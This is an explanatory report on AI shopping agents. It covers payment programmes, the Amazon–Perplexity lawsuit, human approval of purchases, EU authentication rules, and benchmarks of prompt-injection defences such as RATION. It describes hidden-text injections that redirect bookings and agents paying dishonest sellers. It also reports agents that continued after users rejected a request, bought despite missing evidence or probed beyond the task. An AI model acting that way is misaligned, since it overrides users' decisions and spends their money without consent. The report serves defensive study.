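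On 18 November Visa extended the programme to merchants and their payment firms, with more than 140 participants. They are testing whether their systems can recognise, authenticate and process a legitimate agent's payment. Adyen, for example, is working on accepting the tokens and using information about the agent in its fraud checks. The family's non-refundable hotel booking could pass all these tests, because the payment would be technically correct.

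### The cost for small developers

Much of this work is about the same for ten customers as for ten million. Before a developer can take live payments through Visa Intelligent Commerce, it must get approval for the programme and join the Trusted Agent Protocol, the token service, the passkey service and the agent registry. It then moves through a test environment, a certification environment and live operation, with Visa's approval at each stage. Connecting to the test environment alone takes about ten business days. Visa publishes instruction files that coding agents can load, which should reduce the programming but can't speed up approvals.

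Card-data rules may be a bigger obstacle. Adyen requires an agent platform that collects card details to meet Level 1 of PCI DSS, the card industry's data-security standard, and to pass Adyen's own security review. Level 1 is meant for companies that handle the most card payments and normally involves a yearly audit by an outside assessor. Adyen's page lists no exception for small platforms.

Each protocol an agent developer supports adds work. Adyen's token service for the Agentic Commerce Protocol is separate from its integration for the Universal Commerce Protocol, which uses Google Pay tokens. Visa and Mastercard also each have their own scheme for agents. If a developer supports only one of these, its users can buy from fewer shops, but supporting all of them means keeping up with every new version.

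Small developers can pay someone else to do much of this. Visa lets a company it calls an agent enabler manage certification for several developers and hold the identifier needed to request tokens. Visa (2026) also announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single integration meant to work across card networks and protocols, which was in a pilot with selected partners in April. A payment form hosted by the provider, like the one GoCardless uses for bank details, can keep sensitive data off the developer's systems. These look like the realistic options for most small developers, although the agent then stops working whenever the intermediary has an outage or ends the contract.

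### Sites can still refuse an agent

A shop may turn away an agent that has a registered identity, a valid token and its user's permission. Melcher and colleagues warn that some platforms may challenge an agent's right to access an account even when the owner has authorised it. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is the main test of this so far.

The dispute concerns Comet, a Perplexity web browser that runs on the user's computer, and its AI assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, as Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains. Amazon sued in November 2025, saying that Perplexity had covertly entered private customer accounts, created security risks and ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because agents don't look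 at advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) took the decision to mean that an agent might break the law by entering an account against the site's wishes, even with the user's permission. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court held Amazon was unlikely to succeed under federal and California computer-access laws, because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

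Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling depends on the facts before the court. Perplexity had argued that its computers never entered Amazon's systems, because Amazon sent its pages to a browser on the user's machine. A developer whose agent browses from the developer's own servers may not be able to make that argument. The ruling covers only computer-access laws, and Melcher and colleagues list breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition among the other claims a site might bring.

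The decision removed an order against Perplexity, but it also left Amazon free to keep agents out with technical blocks. On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store and filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted a statement Perplexity had made to the appeals court.

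The case is still going. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

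Developers therefore have to plan for shops that refuse their agents. The simplest response is for the agent to stop, tell the user that the site doesn't accept it, and provide a link so the user can finish the purchase themselves. An agent that disguises itself as a human shopper might complete more orders, but it would give up the signed identity that other merchants need to trust it.

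## When a person must approve, does the approval protect anyone?

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, asks a person to approve every purchase. It works inside dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents. The user adds a card once and asks the agent to shop. Before the agent pays, the user can review the merchant, items, total, chosen card and any available shipping or recurring-payment terms, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. The user then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.

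The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) reports that the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and works for one transaction. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's warning that an approved payment does not always mean the order was placed, so users should look for the shop's own confirmation.

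For now, the wallet is open only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with an eligible US-issued card. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time period.

On the family's trip, the wallet would require the user's approval for the non-refundable hotel because it requires approval for every purchase. The user might still miss that the hotel is non-refundable. Published descriptions of the approval screen mention shipping and recurring charges but not refund terms.

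### A safeguard or a faster checkout?

Requiring the user to approve each purchase protects well against theft. The payment token doesn't exist until the user approves, so an agent that has followed an injected instruction has no card number to use. The user also sees the actual merchant and total instead of guessing them in advance, and each approval leaves a record that can be used in a later dispute.

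Requiring approval also matches what many shoppers say they want. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. In an American Express survey, 52% of US consumers were comfortable with an agent buying everyday, low-cost items, and 15% were comfortable with one buying expensive items such as appliances.

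Wagman objects that such an agent is only a faster way to check out. OpenAI's own description of the product is similar. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* reports that Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, told CNBC that when people find something they are excited to buy, the company wants to "get them through to that endpoint". A faster checkout is useful, but the user has to be available to approve the purchase, so an agent that finds a cheap room at 3 a.m. has to wait.

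The approval also comes late, after the agent has already decided which hotels to consider and which to drop. The user can tell whether $410 is too much, but not whether the agent passed over a better room.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied eight people who supervised agents on five tasks, including booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said they would "rather do it myself". Zhou and colleagues then built a model that schedules checks by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. But the model assumes that people can redo a step, which isn't true of a non-refundable booking.

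### What people do with approval requests

Most of the measurements come from software development, where agents have been asking for permission the longest. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

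In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

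Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own money. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout.

Many users also turn off approval prompts. About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to The Decoder's account of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users give it more freedom as they gain experience. Some of this added trust may be justified, because experienced users know which tasks the agent handles well.

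Studies of other developers suggest the same thing. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Declining attention may not explain all of the change, because the agents' code may also have improved.

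*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script without showing what the script does. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often review works.

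### Evidence from purchases

The closest evidence on shopping comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 proposed actions. The other seven, including two purchases, went beyond what the user had asked for.

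One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant to approve or deny. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The table shows how many people approved each unrequested purchase when the agent asked.

| Unrequested purchase | Decided on every action | Model handled some | Set rules first |
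|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

In the group that decided on every action, about a third of people approved the insurance and about a third approved the lounge pass. People in this group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. They blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 54% in the second group and 40% in the third. The difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

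The third group's result matters for OpenAI's plan to let users approve purchases in advance. People could have set a rule that decided spending in advance, but 31 of 35 chose "ask". They then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan doesn't establish why, but setting a rule may have made people feel that they had already done the checking. The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because Yan later recruited extra participants for the third group only.

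Nobody in this study spent real money, and some participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass. An unrequested purchase is also easier to spot than a missing refund. Nobody appears to have measured yet how people respond when an agent asks to spend their own money, including in ChatGPT Wallet.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Under the expected-cost rule, a review is worthwhile when *dpL* > *r*, where *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is the loss, and *r* is the cost of asking. The next table keeps the invented figures for the $410 hotel, including a 2% chance of error and a $1 review cost, and takes *d* from the two experiments.

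| Share of errors caught (*d*) | Loss avoided per review (*dpL*) | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, as with the unrequested insurance in Yan's first group | $5.33 | Yes |
| 17%, as early in Anthropic's coding sessions | $1.39 | Yes |
| 13.6%, the average in those sessions | $1.12 | Barely |
| 5%, as after 50 or more prompts | $0.41 | No |
| 0%, a reviewer who approves everything | $0.00 | No |

Rates from coding sessions may not apply to hotels, but the table shows how much the value of a review depends on *d*. If a reviewer approves everything, *d* is zero, so *dpL* is zero however large the loss, and the review costs a dollar without preventing any of it.

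A reviewer who approves everything can also make things worse. When suspicious text on a web page may have led the agent to the hotel, the chance of error was 60% and refusing the booking had an expected cost of $24. Sending it to this reviewer raises the expected cost to $247, because the reviewer approves a booking that the layer would otherwise have refused.

The same rule already favoured allowing the refundable room with the $12 cancellation fee. If attention declines with each prompt, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, asking about that room also makes the user less likely to notice a problem with the next purchase. A purchase layer should therefore ask rarely, and mostly about purchases that are expensive or hard to undo.

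The enforcement layer shouldn't let the agent decide whether to ask for approval. Shimizu and colleagues had 15 people judge 270 cases of clothes shopping and hotel booking as "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". Most answers were "confirm first". The 16 language models tested were less cautious, and some bought even after reporting that necessary product evidence was missing.

People also draw the line in different places. Given 30 to 40 of one person's answers, a simple program could predict the rest with a median score of 0.79 out of 1. What it learned about clothes did not transfer to hotels, so a wallet would probably need separate settings for each kind of purchase.

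### The European exemption for low-risk payments

European law already has a rule for when a payer can skip an approval step. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. The payer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a registered phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

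For online payments, Delegated Regulation 2018/389 also links the authentication to a specific amount and payee, both of which the payer must be able to see. The authentication becomes invalid if the hotel raises the price, but not if it replaces a refundable rate with a non-refundable one at the same price, because the link does not cover refund terms.

Article 18 of the regulation lets a payment provider skip this step when it considers a payment low-risk. The payment must be below a threshold, and the provider's own fraud rate must be no higher than the reference rate for that threshold. These are the rates for online card payments:

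| Payment up to | Reference fraud rate | Fraud per €10,000 of payments |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €6 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €1 |

The fraud rate is the value of unauthorised and fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. A provider that exceeds the reference rate for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption at that threshold. Any provider using the exemption must also analyse each payment as it happens, and cannot exempt the payment if it finds, for example, abnormal spending, an unusual device or signs of malware.

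Like the expected-cost rule, this skips the check when the probable loss is small. But *p* here is the chance of fraud, not the chance that the agent has made a mistake. A purchase the user authorised doesn't count as fraud, however bad the agent's choice was. A bank could keep its fraud rate below 0.01% while its customers' agents regularly booked the wrong hotels.

Under the directive, if a thief makes a payment without strong authentication, the payer bears none of the loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. The loss generally falls on whichever firm chose to skip the check, which may be the issuer or the merchant's payment service provider. This protection covers unauthorised payments, so it would help with the non-refundable hotel only if the law treated a purchase against the user's instructions as unauthorised.

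In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which is meant to replace much of the directive. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept exemptions based on risk and left the details to new technical standards from the European Banking Authority. It also stated explicitly that the payer bears no loss when the payer's or the payee's provider uses an exemption, again unless the payer acted fraudulently. The 2018 reference rates apply until new standards replace them.

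### A payer who is asleep

These rules assume that the payer is present or has already made an agreement with the merchant. Suppose a family in France leaves an agent to watch hotel prices overnight, and it finds a room for €410. Because the price is above €250, only a provider with a fraud rate of 0.01% or less could use the exemption. Even that provider may judge the payment abnormal because the request came from a data centre at 3 a.m.

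The family could authenticate before going to bed, but the authentication needs an amount and a payee, and the agent hasn't found the hotel yet. The regulation allows a single authentication for a batch of payments, linked to the total and to the specified payees. That might suit a family that has already chosen its airline and hotel, but not one that wants the agent to find and choose the hotel.

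Payments that a merchant starts don't need fresh authentication if the payer authenticated when agreeing to them. That helps with a subscription or a regular grocery order, but not with a hotel the family has never dealt with.

ChatGPT Wallet avoids these difficulties for now because the user is present for every purchase and it is available only in the United States. If OpenAI let users in Europe approve purchases in advance, it would have to overcome them. A spending limit that the user approved with a fingerprint is good evidence of consent, but it is not linked to one amount and one payee in the way the regulation requires.

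### What a good request shows

In Shimizu and colleagues' study, people judged each purchase from a short card. It listed the shopper's history and instruction, the relevant facts about the product, the return policy, the price compared with the shopper's limit, and availability. An approval request for the family's hotel could use much the same information. The refundable alternative and the deadline below are invented.

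| Part of the request | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Question | Book this room without the right to a refund? |
| Booking | Hotel name, family room, 9 to 12 July |
| Cost | $410 including all fees, which brings the trip to $1,050 of your $2,000 |
| If you cancel | You lose the full $410 from the moment you book |
| Reason for asking | You said to ask before buying anything non-refundable |
| Alternative | A refundable room at the same hotel for $455 |
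| Deadline | The price expires at 6 p.m. If you don't answer, nothing happens |
| Choices | Book this room, book the refundable room, or keep looking |

The refund terms come first because they are the reason for the interruption. A request that showed only "Hotel, $410" with a fingerprint icon would leave out the one fact the user asked about. Showing the alternative lets the user decide whether flexibility is worth $45, rather than only accept or reject the agent's choice.

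Ordinary code should fill in the price and terms the user sees, just as it should set the limits on a payment token. Otherwise an injected instruction could change what the user reads as well as what the agent buys.

The approval request should also look different from a routine one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and surveys of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since they may reflect only habit or fatigue. For example, a wallet shouldn't stop asking about hotel bookings just because the user has approved ten of them.

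The layer also has to enforce refusals. One interviewee in that study rejected several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. In the hotel example, an agent whose request is rejected might look for the same non-refundable room on another booking site. The layer should therefore record that the user rejected a non-refundable booking for those dates and apply that refusal to every site.

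An operator can test whether approval protects users. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice deliberately wrong proposals, which the tester blocks before they take effect. A wallet could, for example, show a booking for the wrong weekend and cancel it if the user approves. These tests would add interruptions, so they should be rare, but they would let the operator measure *d* instead of guessing it.

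## Can a layer stop harmful actions without blocking legitimate ones?

An enforcement layer can make two kinds of error with the family's trip. It can allow a harmful action, such as paying for a room that doesn't exist, or block a legitimate one, such as buying the $640 refundable tickets. A fair test has to measure both, because a layer can avoid the first error by refusing every purchase, or the second by allowing every purchase.

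*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines three measures that later tests also use. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when not under attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. A layer that blocks too much lowers utility compared with the same agent running without it, but none of the measures directly counts the legitimate actions it wrongly blocks.

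### What the four benchmarks test

In AgentDojo, each attack case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest top-rated hotel in London while an attacker uses hidden text to tell the agent to book the most expensive one in Paris. Ordinary code checks the simulated bookings, because a language model judging them might follow the same hidden instructions. AgentDojo began with 629 attack cases and now has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

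*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of attack, including false entries in an agent's memory, but its tasks take only one step.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these older tests make defences look better than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. The older tests also contain few helpful instructions, so a filter can score well by treating every instruction on a page as an attack. Real checkout pages often say "please log in first", and an agent that ignores this can't finish the purchase. Every AgentDyn task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction.

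*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes working copies of more than 50 services, including PayPal and Gmail. An automated attacker refined DTap's attacks through repeated attempts, whereas those in AgentDojo and AgentDyn mostly follow a standard template.

| Benchmark | Size | Average steps per task | Part closest to a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 400 tasks in 10 scenarios | 1 | E-commerce management |
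| AgentDojo | 97 tasks, at first with 629 attack cases | 3.5 | Travel and banking |
| AgentDyn | 60 tasks, 560 attack cases | 7.1 | Shopping (20 tasks) |
| DTap | 6,682 tasks in 14 domains, of which 3,876 are attacks | Several | Travel and finance |

### How RATION works

In October 2026, researchers at Purdue University and Perplexity, the AI company that Amazon is suing over its shopping assistant, released an enforcement layer called RATION. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, start from the idea that a run can become dangerous even if every action in it is permitted. RATION therefore limits totals as well as single actions. It works in five steps:

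1. **Learning from past runs.** A language model sorts earlier requests into categories, such as trip booking. For each category, RATION records which tools agents used and three totals per run: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processed. It sets a limit for each total at the 95th percentile of past runs.
2. **Reading the request.** When a new task arrives, a language model picks its category and extracts any limits the user stated. These can be permitted values, such as a named recipient, a cap on each action, or a cap on a total. As in Sapien, the model sees no web pages or emails at this stage.
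3. **Checking each call.** A monitor that runs on ordinary code compares every proposed tool call with the limits and the running totals.
4. **Blocking.** If a call breaks a limit the user stated, or uses a tool outside the category's list, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.
5. **Holding.** If a call would exceed a limit learned from past runs, the monitor holds it and asks the agent to reread the user's request. The agent can drop the action or propose it again. Each hold raises that limit by half.

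Suppose the operator has records of 40 past trip bookings and sorts them from fewest tool calls to most. The 38th booking marks the 95th percentile. If that booking took 18 calls and the family's agent proposes a 19th, RATION holds the 19th call and raises the limit to 27.

By design, about one normal booking in twenty will exceed a limit set this way and trigger a false alarm. These false alarms do little harm because the agent can propose the call again. But a hijacked agent can do the same, because RATION puts the question to the model that the attacker's text may have misled. Du and colleagues expect a commercial version to ask the user instead.

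RATION could cap total spending at the family's $2,000 budget, but it has no rule of the form "ask before buying anything non-refundable". If the booking tool had a setting for refundable rates, RATION could restrict the agent to those, but it would then block the $410 hotel without asking anyone.

### RATION against 13 other defences

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 defences that work outside the model. The table gives attack success and utility under attack as percentages.

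| Defence | What it does | DTap: attacks | DTap: utility | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 38.7 | 65.7 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after tool results | 32.5 | 65.5 | 46.2 | 58.0 |
| Instructional | Tells the model to put the user's request first | 32.5 | 64.4 | 31.7 | 52.8 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 31.3 | 63.5 | 47.4 | 56.9 |
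| PI Detector | Screens tool results with a classifier | 26.3 | 54.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Screens for attempts to override instructions | 38.1 | 65.3 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
| DataSentinel | Tests whether a text diverts a second model | 21.6 | 43.5 | 20.6 | 5.0 |
| MELON | Looks for calls that recur without the user's request | 27.8 | 55.2 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| AttriGuard | Looks for calls that depend on instructions in outside text | 26.6 | 58.0 | 1.7 | 35.9 |
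| CaMeL | Plans from the request alone and tracks data | 28.4 | 58.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Twin Agent | Separates reading outside text from using tools | 20.5 | 54.9 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Tool Filter | Picks a fixed set of tools at the start | 11.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | Writes rules for tools and their arguments | 31.1 | 63.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| DRIFT | Sets limits from a plan and updates them | 29.2 | 58.5 | 5.4 | 30.1 |
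| RATION | Limits single actions and running totals | 16.5 | 69.1 | 1.4 | 57.3 |

Tool Filter was the only defence that allowed fewer attacks than RATION on DTap, but it cut utility under attack from 65.7% to 27.3%. On AgentDyn it stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. In their own tests, Li and colleagues found that this happens because Tool Filter removes tools that look unnecessary at the start but that the agent needs later. For example, a shopping agent might not appear to need email until the shop sends a login code.

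RATION raised utility under attack because some agents fail the user's task when they work on the attacker's instead. When the monitor blocks the attacker's action, the agent can return to the user's task. Without attacks, RATION's utility on DTap was 80.4%, compared with 80.7% for the unprotected agent. On AgentDyn, it fell from 68.3% to 63.3%, but the margin of error was about 12 points either way. RATION reduced attack success from 62.5% on AgentDojo and 46.8% on ASB to zero after rounding.

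The parts of the benchmarks closest to a purchase show large improvements too.

| Part of benchmark | Attack success without RATION | With RATION | Utility under attack without RATION | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap travel | 53.3% | 19.2% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| DTap finance | 32.8% | 10.3% | 70.4% | 82.6% |
| AgentDyn shopping | 44.4% | 2.8% | 48.3% | 56.7% |

Nearly a fifth of the travel attacks still worked with RATION in place, too many for a layer to rely on it alone. ASB's e-commerce results provide little evidence about wrongly blocked purchases, because the agent completed none of those tasks even without protection.

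### Which parts of RATION did the work

Du and colleagues also switched on RATION's controls one at a time, using DTap's telecom tasks and all of AgentDyn.

| Controls in use | Telecom: attack success | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
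| Plus the category's list of tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus limits learned from past activity | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the protection came from limits that users stated in their requests. That is encouraging for purchases, where users often name a budget or a merchant. Limits on activity made no difference to attack success on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they reduced attack success by 4.5 points but also reduced utility by 6.3 points. They would probably do little to stop an agent from booking a fraudulent hotel, since the booking takes only one call.

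Activity limits may be more useful when an agent acts unsafely without an attacker's involvement. Du and colleagues tested 12 tasks in which a page the user had asked for was missing. The agent did something unsafe in 10 of them without protection, mostly by probing parts of the site that the user had not mentioned, and in none with RATION.

On the telecom tasks, RATION increased the total number of tokens (the small units in which models read and write text) that models processed by about a third, from 1.63 million to 2.17 million. The total was 2.95 million with DRIFT and 4.29 million with Progent. RATION uses fewer tokens than the other two because it calls a language model only before the task starts and relies on ordinary code after that.

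Setting the limits would be harder for an operator with no past runs. When Du and colleagues learned the limits from invented requests instead, attack success changed by less than one point, but benign utility fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB. A new layer might therefore block many legitimate actions until it had learned from enough real requests.

### What the tests leave open about purchases

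The results depend heavily on the model inside the agent. Du and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on DTap but the older GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 0.0% of AgentDyn cases and 0.2% of AgentDojo cases, which left almost nothing for a defence to improve. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the standard attack text. But 38.7% of DTap's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, so a near-perfect AgentDojo score is weak evidence that an agent is safe with money.

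RATION also worked with four other models on DTap. On travel tasks, attack success with RATION ranged from 8.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 23.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and utility under attack rose for all five models. Du and colleagues did not test the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Attacks tailored to RATION succeeded more often than the standard ones, so its scores against fixed attacks probably overstate its protection against a determined attacker.

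The tests don't measure human review, which the family wanted for the non-refundable hotel. Li and colleagues told agents to complete every task without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents that stopped to ask would have failed the task. Du and colleagues also ran their agents without a person. In their attacks, outsiders planted instructions, so the results don't cover an honest hotel with terms the family would have refused.

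The purchase samples are also too small to measure rare mistakes. AgentDyn has 20 shopping tasks, and RATION's benign utility on them was 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. To measure a 1% rate of wrongly blocked purchases to within 0.2 points, an operator would need to test about 9,500 legitimate purchases.

### Benchmarks that involve payments

Two benchmarks from late 2026 come closer to real spending. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, with real payments through x402. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra made no payment or budget errors, and each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks.

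Weaker models often paid dishonest sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Charging twice and charging more than the listed price made up 79% of the successful tricks.

Chen, Hsieh and Fu recommend checking receipts and listed prices before each payment, which an enforcement layer could do with ordinary code. They work for BlockRun, whose gateway connected the test to the 12 models. The sellers were simulated and each model attempted each task once, so the results are better for finding common mistakes than for estimating how often they happen in real shops.

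Checking the final price against the quote is difficult because honest prices also change. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated traffic using the records of a live payment service. In 14.6% of the honest purchases, the final price was more than 15% above the quote, so a layer that refused every such purchase would block about one honest purchase in seven. Their detector allowed prices up to 45% above the quote and caught only 3% of the sellers who overcharged by 15% to 70%.

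Repeat payments are much easier to catch. The same detector flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice, because each request had an identifier that distinguished a duplicate payment from a second purchase.

Srivastava and Paul also measured how many attacks the detector caught when they let it flag more honest sessions.

| Honest sessions the detector may flag | Attacks caught |
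|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

At the 10% setting, the detector actually flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, and it did no better than chance on 8 of the 20 kinds of fraud. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, as ToolGuardian's description-only results also showed.

Some of this fraud would be easier to catch in an ordinary online checkout. Srivastava and Paul note that when a price is tied to a particular checkout, a layer can compare the charge with that exact price. The hotel's signed checkout in AP2 could provide such a price, but it would not help if the hotel quoted an unfair price from the start.

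### When harmful purchases are rare

Attacks probably make up a far larger share of benchmark tasks than of ordinary purchases. They make up 58% of DTap's tasks, for example. A layer that performs well on such a mix can still block many more legitimate purchases than harmful ones in everyday use.

If 0.1% of purchases are harmful, a layer that stops 90% of harmful purchases and 1% of legitimate ones will stop 900 harmful purchases and 9,990 legitimate ones in every million. Only about 8% of the purchases it stops are harmful.

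In general, the share of stopped purchases that are harmful is *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the share of all purchases that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful purchases the layer stops, and *f* is the share of good purchases it stops. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Harmful purchases | Harmful ones caught | Good ones stopped | Number caught | Number of good purchases stopped | Share of stops that are harmful |
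|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 6.5% | 900 | 64,935 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% barely changes the last column, but cutting false alarms by 90% raises it to almost half. The 6.5% row uses the false-alarm rate from Agentic Commerce Bench. If attackers target agents more often, a larger share of purchases will be harmful, so a larger share of the same layer's alarms will be correct.

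Whether 9,990 false stops are acceptable depends on whether the layer refuses those purchases or asks a person to review them. Suppose a harmful purchase loses $410 and a good one is worth $60, as in the earlier cost example. Refusing every flagged purchase would prevent $369,000 in losses but forfeit $599,400 from good purchases. Paying $1 to have a person review each one would cost $10,890. A reviewer who caught 80% of the harmful purchases would prevent $295,200 in losses. Even one who caught 13.6%, the average in Anthropic's coding experiment, would prevent about $50,000.

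This makes review look much better than refusal for an alarm of this quality, provided the reviewer approves the good purchases. But only about one request in twelve would be for a harmful purchase, and reviewers who rarely find a problem may stop looking for one.

Reviewing individual payments costs too much when the payments are tiny. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's records was $0.007. A $1 review would cost about 143 times that much, though it would add little to the cost of a $410 hotel. They estimate that their detector breaks even at a median payment of around five cents. Below that, they recommend reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up, rather than each payment.

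### Legitimate agents that merchants turn away

A purchase that passes the enforcement layer can still fail the merchant's fraud checks. Many fraud tools look for signs of a human shopper, such as typing rhythm, mouse movement, clicks and device characteristics, according to Chargebacks911. A person pauses, scrolls and corrects typing errors, whereas an agent may fill in the whole form at once or send the order without opening a page. Software trained on human shoppers treats either behavior as a sign of an attack.

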